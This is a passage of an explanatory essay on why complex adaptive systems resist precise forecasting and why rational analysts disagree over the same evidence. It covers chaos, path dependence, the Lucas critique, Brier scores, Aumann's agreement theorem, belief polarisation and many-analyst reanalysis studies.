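# Forecasting complex adaptive systems: why precision fails, why analysts disagree over the same evidence, and how to state claims that can be revised

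## What makes complex adaptive systems hard to forecast

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to the whole. Economies, ecosystems and immune systems are the usual examples, but societies and scientific fields, including artificial intelligence research, also fit the description. Governments, firms and researchers forecast such systems all the time because budgets, investments and regulations depend on what the systems will do next. Short-term weather forecasts have improved a great deal, but *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) reports that contradictory claims have marred social and economic prediction, and that each new method or source of data revives the hope of accuracy.

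Complex adaptive systems are hard to forecast partly because analysts often reach different conclusions from the same data. But the systems themselves would make a precise forecast impossible even if every analyst agreed.

The standard account of these systems comes from the computer scientist John Holland. His *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006) describes large numbers of components, or agents, that interact and adapt or learn. The agents have four features. They act in parallel, sending and receiving signals at the same time. Their actions depend on the signals they receive, and an action may itself be a signal to other agents. They combine small groups of rules as building blocks to handle situations they have never seen. Their rules also change over time, mostly in ways that improve performance.

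A market has all of these features. Thousands of traders post orders at the same moment. One of them sells whenever the price falls 5% in a day, her sale pushes the price down further, and the lower price triggers another trader's rule. Traders build strategies from familiar pieces and drop the strategies that lose money. A research field works similarly, with laboratories in place of traders and published results in place of prices. A striking result attracts imitators, who recombine known methods and abandon those that stop producing papers.

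In both cases the agents learn from poor information. Holland called this the credit assignment problem. His example was chess, where a player learns at the end that she has won but gets little help in working out which early moves set up the win. He saw the same problem in science and business, where the early, costly work that makes later successes possible is hard to recognise and reward.

Complex adaptive systems rarely reach equilibrium, in Holland's view, so much of the mathematics used elsewhere in science, from theorems about steady states to ordinary regression, applies to them only occasionally. Studying each part separately and adding up the results does not work either, because the interactions matter as much as the parts. *Adaptive Computation* (2016), an article on Holland's legacy, adds that adaptive systems build internal models of their surroundings and use them to make predictions.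 Anyone forecasting a market therefore has to forecast the behavior of participants who are making forecasts of their own.

Four obstacles stand in the way of a precise forecast. They can occur together, but the remedy for one is often useless against another.

### Sensitivity to starting conditions

A deterministic rule takes a number x between 0 and 1, computes 4x(1 − x), and repeats the calculation on the result. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994.

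If the measured starting value is off by one millionth, each step multiplies that small error by the size of 4 − 8x, which lies between 0 and 4 depending on x. Over a long run the typical factor (the geometric mean) is 2, so the error roughly doubles at each step. Twenty doublings multiply it by 1,048,576, which makes it as wide as the whole interval from 0 to 1 and the forecast useless.

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review by physicists, give the general formula. If δ is the initial error and Δ the largest error the user will tolerate, the forecast holds for a time of about

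T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate. For the map above λ equals ln 2. The logarithm is what hurts. An instrument a thousand times better adds ln 1000 / ln 2 steps, which is about 10, and the next thousandfold improvement adds only another 10.

How much chaos matters for economies is less clear than popular accounts of the "butterfly effect" suggest. Holland thought that chaos only occasionally influenced complex adaptive systems, because agents keep revising their information, much as weather forecasters keep adding new observations. Boffetta and colleagues restrict their review to an observer outside the system to avoid the problem of a system that predicts itself, but economists and sociologists are part of the systems they study.

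### Path dependence

A Pólya urn, named after George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats. Whichever colour comes up first is twice as likely as the other to come up on the second draw.

The chance of two reds in the first two draws is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blacks is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). As the drawing continues, the share of red settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

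Better measurement does not help here, because the forecaster already knows the starting state exactly. She lacks the results of early draws that have not happened yet, so waiting helps a great deal. Someone who has seen 70 reds in the first 100 draws can say with roughly 95% confidence that the final share of red will lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

A research field resembles the urn to the extent that newcomers choose topics in proportion to how many people already work on them, and a market resembles it to the extent that buyers pick the product their acquaintances own. Neither matches the urn exactly, because quality also narrows the range of possible outcomes. A bad enough product loses its customers no matter how early it took the lead. Still, small early events can matter a great deal, and it is hard to predict which ones will. Holland observed that every carefully studied complex adaptive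 system has "lever points", where a simple intervention has a lasting effect, and that there is no theory of where to look for them.

### Reactions to the forecast or the policy

Traders, voters and scientists hear what governments and forecasters announce, and they act on it. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, turned this fact into a criticism of the large statistical models that economists used to compare policies. Such a model has the form

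y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Economists modelled the next period's economy as a function of its present state, policy and other outside forces, random shocks, and a set of fixed parameters. They estimated the parameters from past data, then changed the policy inputs to simulate different policies. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise the decision rules of households and firms, which depend on people's expectations, which in turn depend on policy. A new policy therefore changes the parameters, so the simulation uses values that no longer hold.

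His example was the Phillips curve, the pattern in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and higher output. In his model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. They mistake part of any general inflation for extra demand for their product, so they produce more. Output therefore rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than sellers expected.

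Some invented numbers show what follows. Let each percentage point of unexpected inflation raise output by 0.5%, and let inflation average 2%. In years when inflation reaches 4%, output runs 1% above trend, and an economist who plots the data finds a dependable trade-off. The government then decides to hold inflation at 4% for good. Sellers come to expect 4%, the surprise vanishes, and output goes back to trend. The economist had described the past correctly and still gave bad advice. (The strength of the response can shift too: when the general price level becomes more volatile, Lucas's sellers put more of any price rise down to it and react less.)

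The errors can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for investment that stays off for five years on average and then on for one. He calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the one predicted by assuming that firms treat the credit as permanent, although he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower that ratio somewhat.

He also limited the critique. He thought it only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasting, since forecasters keep adjusting their equations to recent errors, and he believed that economists could still predict the effects of a policy rule that the public knows and understands. Keynesian economists have questioned how much of the joint rise of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s the critique explains. That seems a fair question, because the argument shows that the numbers in a model can change when policy does, but it takes evidence to establish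 how much they changed in a given case.

A published forecast can change people's behaviour, as a policy can. Suppose 1,000 drivers would cross a bridge on a holiday morning without a forecast, but one driver stays at home for every two cars in the official forecast. A forecast of 1,000 cars would defeat itself, because only 500 would cross, but a forecast of 667 would be accurate. A forecast can therefore be accurate even when people react to it, provided that the forecaster knows how they react and they go on reacting in the same way. A prediction can also fulfil itself, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads worried depositors to withdraw their money. *FuturICT* (2011), a paper on a programme for large-scale modelling of society, expressed the hope that richer data would reveal in advance whether a prediction would defeat itself, fulfil itself or make no difference. The difficulty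 with learning agents is that the drivers may notice that the forecast has been adjusted and start to discount it.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued on purely logical grounds that nobody can predict the future course of history. He made the argument in a 1957 preface, quoted at length in Naimisha Forest's blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*. His premises were that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction, and that "historicism", his name for the search for such a theory, therefore fails.

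Popper's argument depends on the claim that the growth of scientific knowledge cannot be predicted. His short defence was that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow, because anyone who could state the discovery now would already have made it. He admitted that this was not a proof, but claimed to have proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

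Popper's argument is narrower than its conclusion suggests. He wrote that it rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. Foreseeing the content of a discovery means already having made it, but one can expect somebody to find a vaccine within five years without knowing the formula. The short version of the argument therefore does not rule out forecasts of whether and when a problem will be solved, though these remain difficult for other reasons. Forecasts of what people will do with an unknown discovery are harder to exempt. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports Hudelson's objection that Popper never showed that laws of social development cannot exist. The obstacle is greatest when forecasting a research field, which produces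 new knowledge, and much smaller when forecasting how many pensioners a country will have in ten years.

### What remains predictable

*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) calls the belief that scientists can hardly ever predict such systems "misguided and dangerous". Examples partly support this objection. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) says that the stock market's daily ups and downs are hard to predict, but the consequences of a central bank's change in interest rates are partly foreseeable. In *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, an essay on Popper, Petrusek (1991) allowed prediction only for the routine, repetitive side of social life.

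Even the chaotic map is partly predictable. The first few steps are easy to forecast. Beyond twenty steps, a forecaster can't predict the exact value but can still say with confidence that, for almost any starting point, the values will average 0.5 over a long run, falling below 0.1 about 20% of the time and above 0.9 equally often.

People often forget that averages are safe to forecast only when the individual choices are independent. If 1,000 people each choose between two doors by tossing a coin, nobody can predict any one person's choice, but the number who take the left door will be between about 470 and 530 in roughly 95% of trials. If 1,000 draws from the Pólya urn replace the coin tosses, every total from 0 to 1,000 reds is equally likely. Each draw depends on the ones before it, so chance differences accumulate instead of cancelling out.

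Whether trends can support forecasts is disputed. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* cites Moore's law, the long and regular improvement of computer chips, as proof that forecasts sometimes succeed. Popper accepted that watching trends is useful in practice, but he denied that a trend can support a prediction at all, because a trend, unlike a universal scientific law, lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Together, these views suggest that extending a trend is a respectable forecast if the forecaster can say which conditions keep it going and has some reason to think they will last.

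### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

People use the word "uncertain" for at least three situations. If an urn is known to hold 50 red and 50 black balls, the colour of the next ball is a matter of chance, and no amount of study improves on 50%. If the mixture is fixed but hidden, the forecaster also faces ignorance, which she can reduce by drawing and replacing a few hundred balls. The uncertainty in the chaotic map is ignorance too, because the map's rule contains no chance and all the uncertainty comes from imperfect measurement of x.

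Deep uncertainty means that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. Suppose an attendant hidden behind a curtain may have begun swapping balls in the urn in response to the bets. Seventy reds in 100 draws support a forecast of about 70% for the next draw if he is leaving the urn alone, but may support no forecast if he is swapping balls. More draws will not necessarily show which he is doing, since he can change his habits. Similarly, Lucas and the model builders could consult the same data but disagreed over which numbers would stay constant. Forecasters disagree about whether stating a probability is useful in such cases.

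### Calibration, the Brier score and epistemic humility

A single correct forecast seldom shows whether it was a genuine prediction based on evidence or a lucky guess, a distinction Jordan (1963) drew in *Philosophy and Ideology*. Many forecasts together can show the difference, because they can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability, about 70% should happen.

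The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance. Each event that happens adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the total, and each that doesn't adds 0.8² = 0.64. If eight happen, her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. If only six happen, it is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% every time, regardless of the outcomes. But ten forecasts are too few to show that she is poorly calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% ten times will see six or fewer of the events happen about one time in eight.

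In general, someone who states probability q for events that happen with frequency p can expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The squared term is the penalty for poor calibration. In the example with six hits, it adds (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to the 0.24 that even a perfectly calibrated single number would have scored.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A colleague says 90% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. He says 15% on the other 80, and it rains on 12. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores 0.12 because he can tell wet days from dry ones, an ability forecasters call resolution.

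Epistemic humility means holding a claim with no more confidence than the evidence and one's methods support, and being ready to revise it. Sounding unsure, which people often mistake for humility, can misreport the evidence as much as overconfidence does. The scoring rule gives the same penalty, 0.04, to a forecaster who says 60% when events happen 80% of the time and to one who says 80% when they happen 60% of the time.

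After seeing 70 reds in 100 draws, the observer of the Pólya urn can reasonably forecast a final share of red between 0.6 and 0.8. Forecasting exactly 0.70 would be overconfident, and insisting that the share could still end up anywhere would ignore the evidence from the draws. If the next 100 draws brought only 40 reds, more than four standard deviations below what Pólya's rule leads her to expect, lowering the range would not be enough, because she would have good reason to doubt that the urn follows that rule at all.

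## When rational people can disagree about the same evidence

Two people can watch the same 100 draws from an urn and make different forecasts without either being at fault. One may have started with a different belief about the urn's contents, or may suspect that an attendant is swapping the balls. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability from evidence, has a separate term for each cause.

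The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

A person's prior is the probability she gives a hypothesis before she sees the evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises her probability for the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

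Suppose two analysts want to know whether a job-training scheme raises wages. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that it does, and the second thinks there is a 60% chance. A trial then finds higher wages, a result both consider three times as likely if the scheme works as if it doesn't. The first analyst's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. The second's rise from 3:2 to 9:2, or about 82%. Both analysts' odds tripled, but the gap between their probabilities grew from 50 percentage points to 57.

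The gap closes again if similar, independent results keep coming. The analysts' estimates are 50% and 93% after two trials, and 96% and 99.7% after five. A temporary widening of the gap therefore doesn't show that anyone is ignoring the evidence.

Analysts who start from the same prior can also reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) imagine that Smith and Jones have left a chess game unfinished. Alice and Bob see the board and agree that White is ahead. Alice believes that Smith is playing White and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob believes that Smith is playing Black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

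Suppose the stronger player is ahead 80% of the time, and Alice and Bob both start at 50% on whether Smith is stronger. Alice is sure that Smith has White, so her likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and she moves up to 80%. Bob leans only slightly toward Smith having Black, giving him a 41% chance of having White, but that is enough to make Bob's ratio 0.8 and move him down to 44%.

They could resolve their disagreement by asking who has the white pieces, but not by looking at the same board again. That question is a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side. The analysts of the training scheme have no crux about the trial because they interpret it the same way. They can only wait for more evidence or examine where their priors came from.

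### Aumann's agreement theorem

Different priors can keep people apart, but different evidence alone cannot if their posteriors are common knowledge. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if each person has seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know a fact, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

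He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, the first gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss and the second gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. This is harder to work out if each has made several tosses and doesn't know how many the other has made, because 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They may then need several rounds of announcing and revising their numbers, but the theorem implies that they will keep revising until the numbers match.

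The proof starts from the narrowest event that both people commonly know to have happened. The first person's posterior must be the same whatever private information she could have received within that event, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Averaging her posterior over those possibilities gives the probability of the outcome given the commonly known event, so her posterior equals that probability. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Because they share a prior, that probability is the same for both, so their posteriors must be equal.

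Two rational people can disagree even when each knows the other's probability. Aumann's counterexample uses four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns whether the card is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4, and Ben learns only whether it is card 4. Each estimates the probability that the card is 1 or 4. Suppose it is card 1. Ann knows the card is 1 or 2, so her probability is 1/2. Ben knows only that it isn't 4, so his is 1/3. Each can deduce the other's probability. But Ben can't rule out card 3, and if the card were 3, Ann couldn't tell whether his probability was 1/3 or 1, so he can't be sure that she knows it. If he announces 1/3 and she then announces that hers is still 1/2, he can rule out card 3, and his probability also becomes 1/2.

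Real disputes rarely meet these conditions. Experts read one another's conclusions but seldom exchange repeated rounds of announcements, and they don't always trust what they hear. The assumption of a common prior is even more doubtful. Aumann took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. He did not think the evidence conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic errors in handling probabilities. The theorem is therefore most useful as a checklist of possible causes of disagreement. When two people have compared their conclusions at length and still disagree, they must have different priors, or at least one of them must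 doubt the other's honesty or reasoning.

### Why more evidence may not bring agreement

Economists often defend the common prior by appealing to learning. If two people watch the same long series of informative signals, and neither rules out the truth at the start, both should end up near it. The five trials of the training scheme worked this way. But the analysts knew the likelihood ratio exactly, and *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that agreement can depend on that certainty.

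Their argument applies to two economists reading a growing literature on a policy. The first gives the policy a 1/3 chance of working and the second gives it 2/3. The first expects 70% of studies to be positive if the policy works and 30% if it doesn't, give or take half a percentage point. The second expects 72% and 28%, with the same margin. Each also gives a tiny probability to the studies carrying no information about the policy, in which case every share of positive results is equally likely.

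After thousands of studies, the share settles at 70%. The first economist becomes almost certain that the policy works. The second didn't expect informative studies to produce a share of 70%, so she decides that the literature is worthless and stays at 2/3. If the share had settled at 72%, she would have become almost certain and he would have stayed at 1/3. Each began nearly sure of learning the truth and nearly sure that the other would not. Reducing their doubts and bringing their expectations closer together doesn't prevent this disagreement, as long as the margins around those expectations shrink enough that they never overlap.

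People can have good reason to give a large amount of evidence no weight. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who look for radioactive residue as a sign of a secret weapons programme. If the inspectors found residue at three sites, it would look like proof, but if they found it at every site in the country, they would suspect a faulty instrument.

Both economists expect about 70% of future studies to be positive, because they can read that rate directly from the record. They disagree on what the studies show about the policy, which is the question a government cares about.

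Acemoglu and colleagues found that some kinds of slight uncertainty prevent eventual agreement and others don't, depending on how quickly the probability of surprising frequencies falls away. When it falls as fast as in a normal distribution, their standard example still ends in agreement. They also proved that, when the uncertainty is small enough, the two people's beliefs stay close together for a long time before they separate. Since people only ever see a finite amount of evidence, that period of closeness may be the relevant one for many practical disputes. The theorem shows that shared evidence does not guarantee agreement, but it does not show how often people who share evidence fail to agree.

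### The death penalty experiment

Psychologists have studied a more dramatic kind of disagreement, belief polarisation, in which people with opposed views read the same evidence and each becomes more confident in their view. The best-known experiment is in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied the order. The students first saw a brief result, then the details with criticisms and replies. At each stage they rated how far their views had moved, on a scale from −8 to +8.

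Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points more convincing than its rival, while opponents rated the rival study 2.2 points more convincing. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

Lord and colleagues thought the lopsided ratings could be defensible, since a reader may reasonably be harder on a report of a herbal cure for cancer than on a report that fits everything else she knows. They objected to the next step, in which the students used evidence they had already discounted to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it.

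Later critics doubted that the students had polarised, because the students had estimated their own change of mind, which is difficult to do. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also relied on reported change and found polarisation on capital punishment. Researchers who instead measured attitudes before and after the reading have generally not found the two camps moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, separated people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who had been neutral and then formed a view. They concluded that genuine polarisation happens, but infrequently.

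The 1979 design also lacked a control group. Every student read mixed evidence, so the experiment could not show what the same students would have reported after reading only one side, or nothing. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports three large survey experiments that found no sign that unwelcome information pushed people the other way. The eight corrections in a later *Errata* do not change that conclusion. In an experiment that Coppock describes in *Persuasion in Polarized America*, people read a newspaper article in favour of a flat tax. Republicans in an online sample moved 1.13 points towards the tax on a seven-point scale, and Democrats moved 0.54 points towards it. In the 1979 experiment, too, both camps at first reported moving in the direction of a study's finding, when they had seen only its brief result.

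Even if the students did polarise, Jern and colleagues argue that this would not prove them irrational. To show why, they model two people, Alice and Bob. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but she gives only a 20% chance that most experts think it does. Bob's numbers are the reverse. Both assume that a study has a 90% chance of finding the truth when the experts are right, but that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes a study equally likely to go either way.

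Two conflicting studies, one positive and one negative in a given order, have a probability of 0.25 if the experts are wrong and 0.09 if they are right. The conflict is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, and Alice and Bob each believe that the experts disagree with them. By Bayes' rule, Alice goes from 80% to about 88% and Bob from 20% to about 12%. Neither has counted a prior twice, since the discount each applies to the unwelcome study follows from the calculation.

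Rational people can update in opposite directions on the same evidence when something besides the hypothesis affects that evidence and they hold different views about it. If Alice and Bob agreed completely on how probable the studies were under each hypothesis, they would have to move in the same direction. They could not even move towards each other, which most people regard as the reasonable response to mixed evidence. Jern and colleagues generated thousands of random examples with such a third factor, and people polarised in between 5% and 12% of them. Rational polarisation therefore doesn't require a contrived example, though random examples don't show how common it is in life.

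They did not claim that the students of 1979 reasoned like Alice and Bob. To test how people do reason, they gave 417 online participants a medical puzzle with two contradictory test results. When Bayes' rule called for more confidence, and a prompt reminded participants that both tests could not be accurate, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control condition. Without the prompt, the most common response was to become less confident. They called these results "qualified support", which seems right, since many participants did not follow the rule.

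Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, likewise argue that unbiased readers can polarise. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, raises a difficulty for all such accounts. Under the standard Bayesian assumptions, nobody can rationally expect her own belief to move in a particular direction. Before reading, Alice, for example, should expect two favourable studies to take her to 96%, two unfavourable ones to take her to 54%, and a mixed pair to take her to 88%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 80%, where she began. A student who foresees that four years at a certain university will make her more left-wing, whatever she reads there, breaks this rule. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, argues that real political polarisation is often predictable in this way. He thinks it can still be rational, but only if we give up some of the standard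 assumptions.

### Does the evidence support only one attitude?

The analysts who started at 10% and 60% both followed Bayes' rule, so whether both were rational depends on their priors. Philosophers disagree about whether different priors can both be rational. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude towards any claim, so at most one of the two analysts was rational. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can sometimes justify more than one attitude.

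Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) with a thought experiment about a juror who has heard all the evidence and believes that it permits either conclusion, guilty or innocent. White asked why she should bother to weigh the evidence, since a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random would also leave her with a belief that the evidence permits. Taking the pill would plainly be a poor way of reaching the truth, so White concluded that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

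Miriam Schoenfield replied in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that the juror has her own standards for weighing testimony and thinks they tend to lead to the truth. A pill might give her a verdict that her standards reject, so she has a good reason to refuse it, even if a juror with other standards would be rational to reach that verdict. A defender of uniqueness will ask why she trusts her standards over the other juror's once she grants that his are equally rational. Neither juror can answer without relying on some standard.

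Thomas Kelly gave a different argument in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013). Following William James, he observed that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims compete. A bold juror may believe the defendant is guilty on evidence that leaves a cautious one undecided. The argument is persuasive for yes-or-no belief but less so for probabilities, because both jurors might put the probability of guilt at 85% and differ only over whether that is enough for belief.

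Uniqueness is easy to accept for an urn known to hold 50 red and 50 black balls, where anyone who didn't put the chance of drawing red at 50% would need to explain why. It is much harder to accept for a new policy with no close precedent, because nobody has produced a procedure that yields the one correct prior. Even someone who believes in uniqueness must therefore admit that her own prior may not be the correct one.

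### When an equally informed peer disagrees

Suppose an analyst reaches a conclusion and then learns that an equally well-informed and competent peer has reached a different one. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of two friends splitting a restaurant bill equally. They have been equally accurate at mental arithmetic for years, but one calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. Christensen thought each should become much less confident and take the two answers about equally seriously until they have checked.

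Adam Elga supported a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Suppose the first friend gives her own answer a 70% chance of being right whenever they disagree, just because it is hers. After 100 disagreements, she would estimate that she had been right in about 70 of them and conclude that she was better at arithmetic, without having checked any of the bills. Elga found this absurd, and it is hard to see how she could defend it.

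Kelly denied that people have a general duty to move towards their peers' opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One analyst reads it correctly and says 20%, while her peer misreads it and says 80%. A rule of equal weight would have both say 50%, regardless of what the evidence supports. On Kelly's view, the peer's opinion is one more piece of evidence alongside the original evidence, so the analyst who reasoned well may not need to move as far. This is hard to apply because the peer who misread the evidence also feels that he reasoned well.

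The restaurant bill example supports Christensen and Elga's view because the friends have a long record and nothing else distinguishes them. Even Christensen allows exceptions when something else does. If the second friend says his share is $450, more than the whole bill, the first can reasonably conclude that the second has made a mistake. Policy disputes usually fall between these two cases, because the parties seldom have records good enough to show that they are peers.

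Taking a peer's estimate into account doesn't always mean averaging it with your own. If both people in Aumann's coin example privately toss heads, each reports 2/3, but the two heads together justify 3/4. Averaging makes more sense when two people have judged the same evidence than when each holds a separate piece of it.

### Sources of disagreement

Suppose two analysts study the same figures on a city's minimum wage and disagree about whether raising it reduced employment. Any of the following could explain their disagreement, and several may apply at once.

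- They may be answering different questions. She may mean teenagers' jobs within a year while he means all jobs within five. Writing out the exact claim, with a date and a measure, sometimes ends the dispute at once.
- They may have different priors. She may know a body of theory or earlier cases that he gives little weight. Each can state a probability from before the figures came out and say what it rests on.
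- They may read the evidence differently, as Alice and Bob did with the chessboard. If he thinks that employers under-report dismissals, the same figures will have a different likelihood ratio for him. This is where a search for cruxes is most promising, and opposed forecasters of AI have tried one.
- They may have made different analytic choices, such as which cities to compare or which years to leave out. Analytic flexibility, the range of defensible choices between receiving data and reporting a result, can separate analysts who agree on everything else. Researchers have measured its effect by giving the same data to many independent teams.
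- One of them may have made an error, in the arithmetic, the code or the use of probability. Rerunning the work can settle this, which makes it worth doing before anyone argues about priors.
- One or both may have a motive for preferring an answer, such as an employer, a party or an earlier publication to defend. Harsh treatment of unwelcome studies is weak evidence of motive, since an honest sceptic also treats them harshly. A better test is to ask each analyst to approve the method before seeing the result.

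## Five hundred reanalyses of a hundred published studies

A many-analyst study gives independent analysts the same data and the same question. In April 2026, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues published an unusually broad one in *Nature*, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They had 457 analysts carry out 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies.

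Earlier projects had mostly given many teams a single dataset. In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues reported on 29 teams that had used the same records of 2,034 players to investigate whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The median team found that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin. One team found slightly lower odds, and another found odds nearly three times as high.

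In 2020 Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published 70 teams' answers to nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions. The teams had all analysed the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the project, reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from 6% to 84%. Nearly all the teams agreed on the question where 6% said yes, but on five of the questions between 22% and 37% did. The commentary argues that the yes-or-no format adds to the disagreement, which seems right, since two teams with almost the same result can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. Other projects have given many teams the same data on immigration or on children's lives.

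The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl raised a more basic objection to the referee study. They read the teams' reports and concluded that the teams had answered at least four different questions, so differing answers were to be expected. Some teams asked whether darker-skinned players get more red cards. Most asked whether referees treat them differently from otherwise similar players, which means adjusting for factors such as position. Others looked for the variables that best predict red cards, and a few tried unorthodox methods to add something new.

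### How the hundred claims were chosen

The organisers of a study that uses a single dataset may also have happened to pick an awkward one, so Aczel and colleagues started from a random sample. The research programme SCORE had drawn 600 articles from about 30,000 published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to psychology. SCORE obtained the data where it could. For 91 of the final 100 studies, it also reproduced the original result using the original method. It dropped papers that failed this check.

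The organisers took one statistically significant claim from each paper. The claim had to state a direction, correspond to a single test result in the paper and describe the world rather than the statistics. One claim was that a history of violent conflict makes the threat of weapons proliferation more salient.

At least five volunteers with experience in statistics separately examined each claim, using the original paper and its data. In the first task, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach one conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. In the second, they had to produce one statistical result to compare with the original. The organisers sometimes fixed a choice in advance for the second task, such as which people to exclude, so these results may vary less than they would have if the analysts had made every choice themselves.

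### Putting the results on one scale

Because one analyst might report a correlation and another a difference between averages, Aczel and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's d wherever they could. For two groups, this is

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary. If tutored pupils score 3 points more than other pupils on a test with a standard deviation of 15, d is 0.2. Standard formulas put other statistics on the same scale. With two equal groups, a correlation r becomes 2r/√(1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.1 also gives a d of about 0.2. Some results, such as those from logistic regression, could not be converted, which left 396 reanalyses to compare with the originals.

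The organisers had decided in advance to count two effect sizes as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other. This is a strict standard, equal to three-quarters of a point on the pupils' test, so they also tried 0.20.

| What the figure counts | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes within 0.05 of the original | 396 reanalyses | 34% |
| Effect sizes within 0.20 of the original | 396 reanalyses | 57% |
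| Studies with every effect size within 0.05 | 95 studies | 5% |
| Studies with every effect size within 0.20 | 95 studies | 23% |
| Same conclusion as the original | 504 reanalyses | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 504 reanalyses | 24% |
| Effect in the opposite direction | 504 reanalyses | 2% |
| Claims that every reanalyst supported | 100 claims | 34% |
| Claims that more than half supported | 100 claims | 80% |

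The figure of 34% appears twice by coincidence, once for individual effect sizes and once for whole claims. The analysts reported different test statistics in 81% of the studies, but *No single recipe for research*, a press release from the Catalan university UOC, mistakenly describes this as 81% of the reanalyses.

The estimates in 43% of the reanalyses were off by more than 0.20, which is nearly half the median original effect of 0.43.

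The conclusions held up better, though some claims were much more robust than others. If each reanalyst had had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original, whatever the claim, all five would have agreed on about 22% of claims and a majority on about 88%. In fact, all five agreed on 34% of claims, and a majority agreed on only 80%.

### Where analysts part ways

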